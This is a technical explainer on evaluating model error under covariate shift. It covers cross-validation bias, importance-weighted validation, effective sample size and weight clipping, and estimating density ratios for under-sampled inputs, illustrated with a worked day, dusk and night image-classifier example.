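# Evaluating AI model reliability where deployment inputs are under-sampled

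## Why an average test score can miss errors where data are sparse

Validation measures a machine-learning model's error on examples it did not learn from, usually taken from the same collection as the training data. If a kind of input is rare in that collection but common where people use the model, the model can fail on it often and still get a good average score. Survey statisticians have the same problem when a sample includes too few people of some kind, and environmental scientists have it when instruments are close together in some places and missing in others. All three fields address it in a similar way, by giving more weight to the under-collected cases. How well this works depends on how many such cases there are and how much the evaluator knows about the inputs the model receives in use.

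### What the score estimates

In the simplest form of validation, a developer sets aside part of the labelled data, called the held-out data, and trains the model on the rest. The developer then compares the model's outputs on the held-out data with the correct answers. A loss function turns each comparison into a number. For a classifier, the loss is often 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate.

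When data are too scarce to set aside a fixed portion for testing, developers use cross-validation. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) describe the usual procedure in *Cross-validation*. The developer randomly divides the observations into equal groups, or folds (ten in their experiments), fits the model to all but one fold, and records the losses on the fold left out. The developer repeats this for every fold, then averages all the losses to estimate the error.

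For linear regression by least squares, Bates and colleagues proved that the average error from cross-validation is closer to the average error of models fitted to many training sets from the same population than to the error of the particular model being evaluated. The usual confidence intervals can also be much too narrow. In a simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 features, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. These results are for the favourable case in which new data come from the same population as the old.

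A model's risk is its expected loss over a stated distribution of inputs and correct outputs, so it depends on which distribution is chosen. The source distribution is the one the labelled validation data came from. The target distribution is the one over which the evaluator wants to know the error, normally that of deployment. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives the basic result that the average loss on a labelled sample is an unbiased estimate of risk (right on average over many samples) if the items are independent draws from the distribution in question. A held-out score therefore estimates source risk. Splitting the data at random does not change this, because both parts tend to have the same gaps.

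Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, describe cross-validation as a way of generating prediction tasks. The sampling design and the splitting procedure together determine which tasks it generates. If deployment brings a different mix of tasks, the average cross-validation error is a biased estimate of deployment error.

Researchers in environmental mapping recognized this problem early because a map shows both where measurements were taken and where predictions are needed. Stations that measure fine-particle pollution are mainly in city centres, as *Validation approaches for satellite-based PM2.5 estimation* (2018) points out, so leaving out some stations and predicting their readings from the others measures accuracy only near stations. Field observations in general cluster in convenient places, according to *Assessing the performance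 of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023), but the finished map has to cover the whole area.

AI 800-3, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a language model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions (benchmark accuracy) from its accuracy on a wider population of similar questions (generalized accuracy), as Executive Gov reported. NIST adds that evaluators who simply average question scores may not make clear which they mean. Even generalized accuracy equals accuracy in deployment only if users ask each kind of question in the same proportion as in that wider population.

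### Covariate shift, importance weights and overlap

Reweighting addresses only one of the ways source and target can differ, covariate shift, in which the frequency of inputs changes but the relation between input and correct output stays the same. For example, a clinic might start to see older patients, while the same symptoms still indicate the same diseases. If the diagnostic criteria also changed, this would not be covariate shift.

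Some such restriction is unavoidable. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an extreme example in which a classifier tells cats from dogs, the pictures stay the same, and all the labels swap. Every formerly correct answer is now wrong, but nobody could detect the change from the new pictures alone.

Real shifts usually combine several kinds of change. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. When they applied it to Maryland, its accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. Maryland might have more people of the kinds that were already hard to predict in West Virginia. It might have kinds of people that West Virginia hardly has. Or people with the same recorded characteristics might have different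 chances of employment in the two states, in which case reweighting the West Virginia data could not give the Maryland error. Their method splits the drop into these three parts, and it needs labels from both states.

Under covariate shift the correction has a simple form. The importance weight of an input $x$, also called the density ratio, is

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

where $p$ is the density of the input in the target distribution and $q$ its density in the source distribution. An input that is three times as common in deployment as in the validation data gets a weight of 3. Importance-weighted validation multiplies each validation loss by its weight before averaging. It requires overlap: every kind of input found in the target must also be able to occur in the source. Where $q(x)$ is zero and $p(x)$ is not, the weight would have to be infinite, and there is no loss to multiply by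 it anyway.

### A worked example

Suppose a team validates an image classifier on 1,000 labelled photographs from three regions, where a region is any set of inputs. Region A might contain photographs taken in daylight, region B those taken at dusk and region C those taken at night. The team also knows what proportion of users' photographs will come from each region.

| Region | Validation items | Errors | Error rate | Share of validation data | Share of deployment | Importance weight |
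|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 18 | 2% | 90% | 60% | 0.67 |
| B | 90 | 9 | 10% | 9% | 25% | 2.78 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 40% | 1% | 15% | 15 |

The unweighted test error is 31 wrong answers in 1,000, or 3.1%. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) states that, for any population made up of separate groups, the overall risk is the average of the group risks, each weighted by the group's share. Using the deployment shares, the team can calculate a deployment error of 0.60 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% + 0.15 × 40% = 9.7%, about three times the unweighted figure. Importance weights give the same result. They count the 18 errors in group A as 12, the 9 in B as 25 and the 4 in C as 60, for a total of 97 in 1,000.

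Region C is under-sampled because its share of the labelled data is much smaller than its share of the target. It contributes 6 of the 9.7 percentage points of deployment error, an estimate based on only ten items, but just 0.4 of a point to the plain average. If the classifier's error at night doubled, to 80% in C, the plain average would rise only from 3.1% to 3.5%, while the deployment error would rise from 9.7% to 15.7%.

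This also matters when a team chooses between models. A second classifier might have errors of 1% in A, 10% in B and 70% in C. Its plain error would be 2.5%, so it would beat the original on the validation set, but its deployment error would be 13.6%. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) warns more generally that ordinary cross-validation on source data is biased under covariate shift, and that settings tuned on such data can be overfitted or overconfident on the target.

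The 9.7% figure is reliable only if the ten night photographs in the validation set are like the ones users will send, and the table cannot show whether they are. If the ten come from lit streets and users take theirs out in the country, the weight of 15 multiplies the wrong error rate.

### Sparse training data and sparse validation data

In the example, the model has a high error in region C, and the team has little evidence about that error. Both problems can come from a shortage of night photographs, but a shortage in the training data has a different effect from one in the validation data and calls for a different remedy. Too few examples of C in the training data may make the model bad at C, while too few in the validation data make the estimate of its error there uncertain without changing the model. Rolf and colleagues similarly say that a lack of variety in evaluation data can obscure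 differences in performance between groups, and that a lack of variety in training data can limit how well the model serves every part of a population.

For the training side they propose a scaling law, according to which the risk in group $g$ is roughly

$$\sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples from the group, $n$ is the number from all groups, and $p$ and $q$ are now exponents that set how fast the error falls. The constants $\sigma_g$ and $\tau_g$ set how much the group's own examples and the examples from all groups matter, and $\delta_g$ is the error that remains however much data there is. A group with few training examples has a higher error if $\sigma_g$ is large, but if $\sigma_g$ is near zero, examples from other groups reduce its error as well as its own do. The law applies only above some minimum group size, so it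 cannot give the error of a group with no training examples.

Experiments confirm that this dependence varies widely. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on eleven data sets of equal size in which the share of one subgroup rose in steps from 0% to 100%. A model for chest X-rays did equally well on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data contained any. But a model for skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on images from one of its data sources when the fine-tuning data excluded that source. Alloula and colleagues attribute the difference to the distance between the model's internal representations of the subgroups. Before fine-tuning, their models had already been trained on a random part of the full data set, which probably included examples from the unaffected groups. Even so, a low count in the training data can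 only suggest that the error is high.

Having few validation items is enough to make an error estimate uncertain. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson's) for the error rate is about 17% to 69% in C, with 4 errors in 10 items, and about 1.3% to 3.1% in A, with 18 errors in 900. Counts as small as C's are common when evaluators report error by slice, meaning separately for named subsets of inputs. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, had five test items per class for a model that recognises activities from a wrist sensor, and they describe the resulting accuracies as statistically fragile. The software toolbox *meval* (2025) switches to a different interval method for one common metric when a group has 50 samples or fewer, because the standard method is unreliable at that size. Evaluators also tend to leave small groups out of the results or merge them into a catch-all category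 such as "other", according to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024).

When a developer randomly splits one collection into training and validation sets, the same region is sparse in both. If the 1,000 validation items are a random fifth of a collection of 5,000, the training set holds about 40 examples of C against 3,600 of A. With so few examples, the model has little chance to learn C and the evaluator has little chance of noticing that it hasn't. A smaller validation set makes errors on C even harder to detect, since a random 100 items from this collection would contain nothing from C about 37% of the time. Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026), in *Beyond the Performance Illusion*, point out that a random split may put too few rare cases into the validation set, or leave them out of the training set entirely, and that the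 failures then appear only in deployment.

They also describe a separate problem with random splits. One of their data sets consists of 10,209 images from 288 drone videos. A random split puts nearly identical neighbouring frames in both the training and test sets, which inflates the score even for the kinds of scene that the data set covers well. Reweighting the items would not correct this.

### Thin, missing or unknown

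How much an evaluator can do about region C depends on which of three situations holds.

In the example, the thinly sampled region has ten labelled items, overlap holds, and the deployment shares are known. A weighted average therefore estimates the average score in deployment, but with more variance, because a few items determine much of the result.

If the collection had no night photographs at all, the region would be unsampled. The remaining 990 items would give a plain error of 2.7%, and reweighting A and B to their deployment proportions would give 4.4%. The reweighted figure would still describe only the 85% of deployment that A and B make up. The error over the whole could be anything from 3.7%, if the model never fails at night, to 18.7%, if it always does. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a start-up in this position that was developing a blood test for a disease of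 older men. The company used students as its healthy comparison group because blood from healthy older men was hard to get. It was told that a classifier would separate the two groups almost perfectly and that conventional methods were unlikely to correct the mismatch. This is an anecdote, but the problem is general, because reweighting cannot supply data on a group with no samples, in this case healthy older men.

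Whether a region has little data or none also depends on how finely one divides the inputs. Pal and colleagues worked with 1,533 short recordings of two people wearing motion sensors. The recordings fell into 14 kinds when sorted by activity, 44 when also sorted by the tilt of the sensor, and 78 when sorted by intensity of movement as well, so there were fewer recordings of each kind on average. Similarly, test data may overlap with deployment inputs for "night photographs" but not for "night photographs in rain". Pal and colleagues use the Good–Turing estimate for the share of inputs that belong to kinds not yet seen. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. The estimate requires observations drawn from the deployment distribution, so it can pick up kinds that are rare everywhere, but not kinds that users often submit and the collectors never looked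 for.

In the remaining case, the target distribution is itself unknown. The team may know its three error rates but not how many users will take photographs at night. The rates of 2%, 10% and 40% still apply, but the team doesn't know what shares to use when averaging them. Deployment shares of 80%, 15% and 5% would give 5.1% instead of 9.7%, and other shares could give any figure between 2% and 40%. A sample of deployment inputs would let the team estimate the shares even without correct answers attached, because importance weights depend only on the inputs. A mapmaker has such a sample from the start, in the grid of places that the map must cover. The developer of a product that nobody has used yet has no such sample, and has to guess the shares or report the error for several plausible mixes.

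## What theory says about reweighted validation errors

Importance-weighted validation estimates the target risk with a weighted average of the validation losses. If the weights are correct and a few other conditions hold, this estimate provably equals the target risk on average over many samples. But an evaluator has only one sample, and when a few of its items have large weights, the estimate can be far from the target risk.

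### Why the weighted average is unbiased

Write $\ell(x,y)$ for the model's loss on an input $x$ whose correct output is $y$. An item from the source distribution has input $x$ with density $q(x)$, and then output $y$ with probability $P(y\mid x)$. Its weighted loss therefore has the expected value

$$E_q[w\,\ell] = \int \sum_y \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\ell(x,y)\,P(y\mid x)\,q(x)\,dx$$

The two $q(x)$ terms cancel, which leaves

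$$\int \sum_y \ell(x,y)\,P(y\mid x)\,p(x)\,dx = R$$

where $R$ is the target risk. Every validation item has this same expected value, so their average does too. In the photograph example, a night photograph turns up in 1% of source draws and has a weight of 15, and 0.01 × 15 = 0.15, its share of deployment.

The derivation, which Kimura and Hino also write out, relies on three conditions. The first is covariate shift, which lets the same $P(y\mid x)$ appear in both lines. The second is overlap, because $q(x)$ cannot cancel where it is zero, so the sum omits any part of the target that the source never reaches. The third is that the weights equal the true ratio. If region C had a weight of 10 instead of 15, the estimate would approach 7.7% instead of 9.7% as the sample grew. The model must also be fixed before anyone uses the validation items. If a developer has tuned the model on those items,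 its losses on them are too low, and weighting does not correct them.

Survey statisticians had this estimator long before machine learning did. Horvitz and Thompson published it in 1952 for probability samples, in which every unit of a population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. If the population has $N$ units and unit $i$ enters the sample with probability $\pi_i$, they estimate the population average as

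$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{\ell_i}{\pi_i}$$

Unit $i$ contributes $\ell_i/\pi_i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is $\ell_i$. Suppose users will send a million photographs, 150,000 of them taken at night. Ten night photographs in the validation set then correspond to a selection probability of 1 in 15,000, so each represents 15,000 photographs. Each daylight photograph represents 667. The average item represents 1,000, and dividing by that gives the familiar weights of 15 and 0.67.

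Survey designers know the selection probabilities because they set them. Most validation sets have no such design, so the evaluator has to estimate the weights, which adds further error.

### From fitting models to validating them

Reweighting entered machine learning as a way to fit models. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, studied models of the wrong form, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. The best line then depends on where the inputs lie. He showed that, as the sample grows, the best weight for each observation is its density ratio, and he noted that survey statisticians already fitted models this way.

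Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, moved the weights to the validation step. Their method splits the data into $k$ folds $T_1,\dots,T_k$ as usual, fits a model $\hat f_j$ to everything outside fold $j$, and multiplies each loss in the fold by its weight:

$$\hat R_{\text{IWCV}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|T_j|}\sum_{(x,y)\in T_j}\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\ell\big(x,y,\hat f_j(x)\big)$$

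Their proof covers the case where each fold is a single item. The model $\hat f_j$ is trained without item $j$, so the cancellation above applies to that item's weighted loss, and its expected value is the target risk of a model trained on $n-1$ items. The average over all $n$ items has the same expected value, so the estimate is exactly unbiased for training sets of size $n-1$ and almost unbiased for size $n$. With fewer, larger folds, the models are trained on less data, and the bias may be larger. The proof makes no assumption about the loss function, the type of model or how it is trained. As with ordinary cross-validation, the result applies to an average over possible training sets, not to the developer's one model.

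Sugiyama and colleagues tested weighted cross-validation as a way to choose between models. In one simulation, they fitted straight lines to 150 noisy points from a curve, with source inputs centred on 1 and target inputs centred on 2. Over 1,000 repetitions, the models chosen by weighted cross-validation had a mean target error of 0.077, compared with 0.356 for ordinary cross-validation and 0.069 for the best available choice. The gap was smaller in a classification problem, where the error rate was 10.8% with weighted cross-validation, 13.2% with ordinary cross-validation and 9.0% with the best choice.

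The gain was smaller still on real data. Sugiyama and colleagues used 14 sets of brain recordings from five people, in which signals drift between sessions. The classifier had to tell which of two movements a person intended. Weighted cross-validation led to a lower error than ordinary cross-validation in three sets and the same error in the other eleven. In those three, the difference was at most 1.3 percentage points on 112 test items, or one or two items. Sugiyama and colleagues point out that an unbiased estimate does not necessarily lead to a good choice, because it also has variance.

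### Dividing by the sum of the weights

The formulas so far divide the weighted losses by the number of items. Many evaluators divide by the sum of the weights instead:

$$\hat R_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w(x_i)}$$

This is the self-normalised estimator, which an evaluator can use when the weights are known only up to a constant factor, because the factor cancels. It also stays within the range of the losses, whereas the unnormalised version can exceed it. If a sample of 20 photographs included two from region C and the classifier got both wrong, those two alone would contribute 2 × 15 / 20, or 150%, to the unnormalised error rate.

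The self-normalised estimator is biased, because its denominator varies from sample to sample along with its numerator. According to Elvira (2018), the bias vanishes quickly as the sample grows. Lecture slides by Rebeschini give the large-sample variances of both estimators. The variance of the unnormalised estimator depends on how much $w\ell$ varies, and that of the self-normalised estimator on how much $w(\ell - R)$ varies, so neither always has the lower variance. For a model that is wrong on every input, the self-normalised estimate is exactly 100%, while the unnormalised estimate varies with the average weight. For a model that is almost never wrong, subtracting $R$ makes little difference. With the error rates of the photograph example and 1,000 random draws from the source, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points for the self-normalised estimator and 3.1 for the unnormalised one.

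Normalising the weights does not help much when one weight is far larger than the rest. Rebeschini notes that the estimate is then roughly the loss on that one item.

### What weighting costs in precision

Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, derive the variance of the unnormalised estimator for $n$ independent source items:

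$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat R_w) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(E_p\big[w\,\ell^2\big] - R^2\Big)$$

If the evaluator could label $n$ items from the target, the variance would be the same expression without the $w$. Weighting therefore reduces precision when losses are large where weights are large. It can improve precision when losses are large where weights are below 1, and people who run simulations choose their source distribution to get this improvement.

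The usual summary of the cost is the effective sample size, which needs only the weights:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the photograph example, the weights are 0.67 for 900 items, 2.78 for 90 and 15 for the ten night photographs. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 3,344, so the effective sample size is about 299. The night photographs account for 2,250 of the 3,344. For large samples, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is close to $n$ divided by the mean squared weight, $E_q[w^2]$, which is 3.34 here. In the regression simulation of Sugiyama and colleagues, the mean squared weight is about 15, so their 150 points had an effective sample size of roughly ten. Weighted cross-validation still selected a good model, presumably because the candidate models differed so much on the target.

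An effective sample size of 299 suggests that the 9.7% estimate is as precise as the error rate on 299 photographs drawn from deployment. That would give a standard error of 1.7 points. The actual figure is higher. Taking the numbers of items in A, B and C as given, and the observed error rates as the true ones, the variance is the sum over regions of

$$\frac{(\text{deployment share})^2 \times \text{error rate} \times (1-\text{error rate})}{\text{number of items}}$$

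This gives a standard error of about 2.5 points, compared with 0.5 points for the unweighted score of 3.1%. Region C accounts for 88% of the variance. If the number of items per region is also treated as random, as in Kouw and Loog's formula, the standard error rises to 3.1 points.

Elvira describes effective sample size in terms of the ratio of the variance of direct sampling to that of weighted sampling. By that standard, the 1,000 photographs are equivalent to about 144 draws from deployment if the region counts are fixed, or 90 if they are left to chance. The formula that uses only the weights, and not the losses, gives a higher figure of 299 because this classifier makes most of its weighted errors where the weights are largest. If the error rates of A and C were exchanged, the same weights would give an effective sample size of about 970. An evaluator looking for failures in under-sampled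 regions should expect errors to be concentrated where the weights are largest, and should compute a standard error from the weighted losses as well as an effective sample size.

The sample value of $n_{\text{eff}}$ can also mislead when the most heavily weighted items are missing. For 100 random items from the source, the formula with the true mean squared weight gives an $n_{\text{eff}}$ of about 30. But 37% of such samples contain no night photographs, which have the largest weights. A sample of 91 daylight and 9 dusk photographs has an $n_{\text{eff}}$ of 67, so it appears more than twice as informative because the night photographs are missing. The average weight in that sample is 0.86 instead of 1, which is a weak hint of the problem.

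### Bounds on the error

A standard error describes the typical deviation. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, proved guarantees that hold for any fixed model with losses between 0 and 1, whatever the pattern of its errors. If $M$ is the largest possible weight, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$R \le \hat R_w + \frac{2M\ln(1/\delta)}{3n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,E_q[w^2]\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

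The largest weight appears only in a term that shrinks as $1/n$. The other term shrinks more slowly and depends on the mean squared weight. At 95% confidence, the two terms in the example are 3.0 and 14.2 points, so the deployment error is at most 26.9%. An older type of bound, which uses only the largest weight, allows a deviation of 64 points either way. Both bounds are loose because they have to cover the worst case. If a team is choosing among 100 models, the first bound has to hold for all of them at once, which raises the margin from 17 points to 30.

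Cortes and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the error of these estimates. If one of the candidate models is always wrong, then under mild conditions there is a fixed positive probability that some candidate's estimate is off by at least $\sqrt{(E_q[w^2]-1)/4n}$, which is 2.4 points in the example. A better proof therefore could not remove the dependence on the mean squared weight.

For many pairs of distributions, the weights have no upper limit. For example, the ratio between two bell curves of equal width but different means grows without limit. The guarantee still holds if the mean squared weight is finite, but the error bound shrinks more slowly, roughly as $n^{-3/8}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$.

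The mean squared weight can be infinite too. Owen (2018) warns in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can produce an estimate with infinite variance. For Gaussians, Cortes and colleagues show that this happens when the source's standard deviation is less than about 0.71 times the target's. They ran simulations on both sides of this limit, using weighted error to choose among linear classifiers. When the source was 0.75 times as wide as the target, the choice improved fairly quickly with more data, but when it was 0.3 times as wide, the chosen classifier still had an error near 50% after 5,000 examples. Overlap held in both cases, since a Gaussian has some density everywhere.

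### How the cost grows with the number of features

Suppose that source and target inputs both follow Gaussian distributions with variance 1 in every coordinate, and that their means differ by 0.5 in each. For one coordinate, with the source mean at 0, the weight is $w(x)=\exp(0.5x-0.125)$ and its mean square is $\exp(0.25)$, or 1.28. The coordinates are independent, so their mean squared weights multiply. For $d$ coordinates,

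$$E_q[w^2] = e^{0.25d}$$

| Coordinates | Mean squared weight | Source items needed for an effective sample size of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 128 |
| 10 | 12 | 1,218 |
| 50 | 268,000 | 27 million |

A shift of half a standard deviation is hard to see in any one coordinate. When 50 coordinates each shift by that much, half of deployment inputs have weights above 518, but only about one source item in 5,000 does. A validation set of 1,000 items will usually contain no items with weights that high, and more than half of its items will have weights close to zero.

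The lecture notes *Monte Carlo methods* show the same exponential growth for Gaussians that differ in spread instead of mean. The error of the estimate still falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ in any number of dimensions, but the constant multiplying $1/\sqrt{n}$ grows exponentially with the dimension.

Only the number of coordinates in which source and target differ matters, because features with the same distribution in both leave the true weights unchanged. This is one reason to weight by a few coarse groups, as in the three-region example, instead of by every pixel of a photograph. Weighting by groups requires the stronger assumption that the error rate within each group is the same in the validation set and in deployment.

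### Skewed estimates in small samples

An unbiased estimator can still produce estimates that are too low most of the time, if the few that are too high are much too high. Kouw and Loog studied this in a one-dimensional classification problem. Their source and target distributions were Gaussians with the same mean and with standard deviations of 0.75 and 1, so the source under-sampled both tails. They fixed a simple linear classifier, drew 10,000 validation sets of each size from 2 to 64 items, and computed the weighted risk of each.

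In the smallest sets the estimates were strongly skewed. About two thirds were below the average by a fairly small amount, while the rest included a few large overestimates. (The paper's abstract reverses these directions, but its histograms, discussion and conclusion all indicate that most samples underestimate the risk.) The skew also affected model selection. When Kouw and Loog used the weighted risk to set a regularisation parameter, which adjusts the classifier's slope, most two-item sets led to a value about 1 too high, while sets with overestimated risk led to one about 2 too low. By 32 items the differences had nearly disappeared.

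Thirty-two items is reassuringly few, but this example had one feature and a mild shift, with a mean squared weight of only 1.6. Kouw and Loog expect problems with more dimensions to need more data. They also note that the skew reverses when the source distribution is wider than the target.

The photograph example shows the mechanism in a larger sample. A random sample of 100 source items has a 67% chance of containing no misclassified night photographs, and the weighted error in such samples averages 3.7%. Each misclassified night photograph adds 15 percentage points to the weighted error. The average over all samples is 9.7%, as expected from the proof, but very few samples have a weighted error close to that.

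Underestimates also tend to look precise, because having too few errors in the sample lowers both the estimate and its computed standard error. Suppose the classifier's true error at night is 20%, which makes its deployment error 6.7%. It will make no errors on ten night photographs about 11% of the time. With the other two error rates as before, the team would then compute a deployment error of 3.7% with a standard error of 0.8 points, which is more than three standard errors below the true value.

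### Clipping, flattening and control variates

The simplest way to limit large weights is clipping, which lowers every weight above some threshold to that threshold. Flattening raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1, where 0 gives the unweighted average and 1 gives full weighting. Kimura and Hino describe a third method, relative weights, which puts a mixture of the source and target densities in the denominator. If the target density makes up a fraction $\lambda$ of the mixture, no weight can exceed $1/\lambda$.

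All three reduce variance by giving under-sampled inputs less weight than their share of deployment. If the model does worse on those inputs, the error estimate is too low. The table shows the effect in the photograph example, again taking the observed error rates as true and the region counts as fixed. Total error is the root mean square error, which combines bias and standard error. The last column repeats the calculation for a tenth of the data, with 90, 9 and 1 items in the three regions.

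| Weights | Weight in C | Expected estimate | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Total error, 1,000 items | Total error, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 15 | 9.7% | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.8 |
| Clipped at 10 | 10 | 7.7% | −2.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| Clipped at 5 | 5 | 5.7% | −4.0 | 1.1 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Square root | 3.9 | 4.5% | −5.2 | 0.8 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| None | 1 | 3.1% | −6.6 | 0.5 | 6.6 | 6.8 |

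With 1,000 items, every reduction makes the estimate worse, but with 100, clipping at 5 is the best of the five. The right threshold depends on the sample size and on the error rate in C, which the team does not know. A clipped estimate also has a small standard error that does not reflect its bias, so a team that clips should report the unclipped figure beside it.

Cortes and colleagues tried clipping the weights in the simulation where the source distribution was 0.75 times as wide as the target. Clipping made no difference until they clipped the largest 1% of weights, and then the chosen classifiers got worse. They expect clipping to help less when the large weights are real than when they are caused by poor estimation.

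Most of the theory in favour of reduced weights concerns training. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for a broad family of flexible models, fitting without weights achieves the best possible convergence rate when the weights have an upper limit. When only the weights' mean square is finite, fitting with clipped weights achieves a similarly sharp rate. These results do not carry over to validation, because an unweighted validation score still estimates the source risk, even though a flexible model may learn the right answer in region C from unweighted data.

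Flattening also began as a training method. Sugiyama and colleagues used flattened weights to fit each model and full weights to choose the power, so their validation estimate stayed almost unbiased. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, argue against relying on a single power because the best one depends on too many unknowns, including the severity of the shift and the noise in the data. They fit models with several powers and average their predictions.

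Control variates reduce variance with far less bias. The method uses a fact that holds for any source and target with overlap: the true weights average exactly 1 over the source distribution. If the average in a sample is above 1, the sample has too many heavily weighted items, and the weighted loss is probably too high as well. Kouw, Krijthe and Loog (2019), in *Robust Importance-Weighted Cross-Validation Under Sample Selection Bias*, subtract a multiple of the excess:

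$$\hat R_\beta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[w_i\ell_i - \beta\,(w_i - 1)\big]$$

For any fixed $\beta$, the correction is zero on average, so it adds no bias. The best $\beta$ is the covariance of $w\ell$ and $w$ divided by the variance of $w$. This choice multiplies the estimate's variance by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the weighted losses and the weights. The evaluator has to estimate $\beta$ from the same sample, which adds a bias that shrinks as $1/n$.

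In the photograph example, the correlation is 0.58, and the best $\beta$ lowers the standard error from 3.1 points to 2.5. Fixing the region counts gives almost the same standard error, because the correction mainly removes the effect of drawing too many or too few night photographs by chance. The remaining uncertainty comes from having only about ten night photographs.

Kouw and colleagues compared cross-validation with and without the correction on 100,000 simulated data sets, each with 50 labelled source items and weights estimated from the data. Over all the data sets, the correction made almost no difference to the models chosen. In the tenth of data sets with the most variable weights, only the uncorrected method chose much worse models. On real measurements for predicting high-ozone days, the correction helped in both groups. The corrected estimate's variance still grows without limit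 as the source becomes narrower, but more slowly than the uncorrected estimate's.

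## How the weights are estimated, and how the estimates go wrong

The results so far assume that the evaluator knows the importance weights. Usually the evaluator has to estimate them by comparing the validation items with a sample of unlabelled inputs from deployment. Sometimes there is no such sample, only a few summary figures, such as the share of users' photographs taken at night. The methods differ in what they compare, but all have difficulty with under-sampled inputs, which have the largest weights and the fewest validation items from which to estimate them.

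### Estimating two densities and dividing

The most direct method estimates the target density and the source density separately, then divides one by the other. Kernel density estimation places a small bump, or kernel, on every observed input and averages the bumps. For source inputs $x_1,\dots,x_{n_s}$ and target inputs $z_1,\dots,z_{n_t}$, the weight is

$$\hat w(x)=\frac{\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_j K_h(x-z_j)}{\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_i K_h(x-x_i)}$$

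The bandwidth $h$ sets how wide the bumps are. If they are too wide, both densities blur and the weights move towards 1. Suppose source and target are Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1 and different means. With plenty of data, Gaussian bumps of width $h$ turn a true weight $w$ into $w^{1/(1+h^2)}$, so a weight of 15 becomes 8.7 when $h$ is 0.5 and 3.9 when $h$ is 1. This has the same effect as the flattening described earlier, but the evaluator did not choose it and may not notice it.

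If the bumps are too narrow, the estimated source density at an isolated item depends almost entirely on its nearest neighbour. With the item's own bump left out, its weight becomes 33 times as large if the neighbour moves from three bandwidths away to four. A bandwidth that suits each density separately may also be a poor choice for their ratio.

Extra features make both problems worse. If data are spread evenly over the feature space, a box spanning one fifth of each feature's range holds 20% of the points with one feature and about three in a million with eight. Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems*, found that kernel density estimation was unstable on the 100 numbers their audio model computed for each recording and worked only after they compressed these to eight.

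### Odds from a classifier

An evaluator can avoid estimating either density by training a second classifier, separate from the model under evaluation, to tell source inputs from target inputs. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that an input $x$ from the pooled data came from the target. With $n_t$ target and $n_s$ source items in the pool,

$$\eta(x)=\frac{n_t\,p(x)}{n_t\,p(x)+n_s\,q(x)}\qquad\text{so}\qquad w(x)=\frac{n_s}{n_t}\cdot\frac{\eta(x)}{1-\eta(x)}$$

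The weight is therefore the classifier's odds, corrected for the sizes of the two sets. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses this formula and computes each fold's weights with a classifier fitted on the other folds. Otherwise, a flexible classifier could memorise the source items and give them outputs near 0, which would make their weights too small.

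With equal numbers of source and target items, an output of 0.50 gives a weight of 1 and 0.51 gives 1.04, while 0.98 gives 49 and 0.99 gives 99. The same change of 0.01 barely affects the weight of a common input but roughly doubles that of a rare one. It is hard to tell from the data whether 0.98 or 0.99 is right, because the two differ by only one source item in 100 pooled items of that kind.

Classifier errors that few people would consider serious can noticeably change the estimated deployment error. In the photograph example, suppose the team adds 1,000 unlabelled photographs from users to its 1,000 validation items. Region C then has about 150 target items and 10 source items, so the classifier should output 0.9375 there, which gives a weight of 15. If it outputs 0.90 instead, the weight falls to 9 and the estimated deployment error falls from 9.7% to 7.3%. If it outputs 0.96, the weight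 rises to 24 and the estimate rises to 13.3%.

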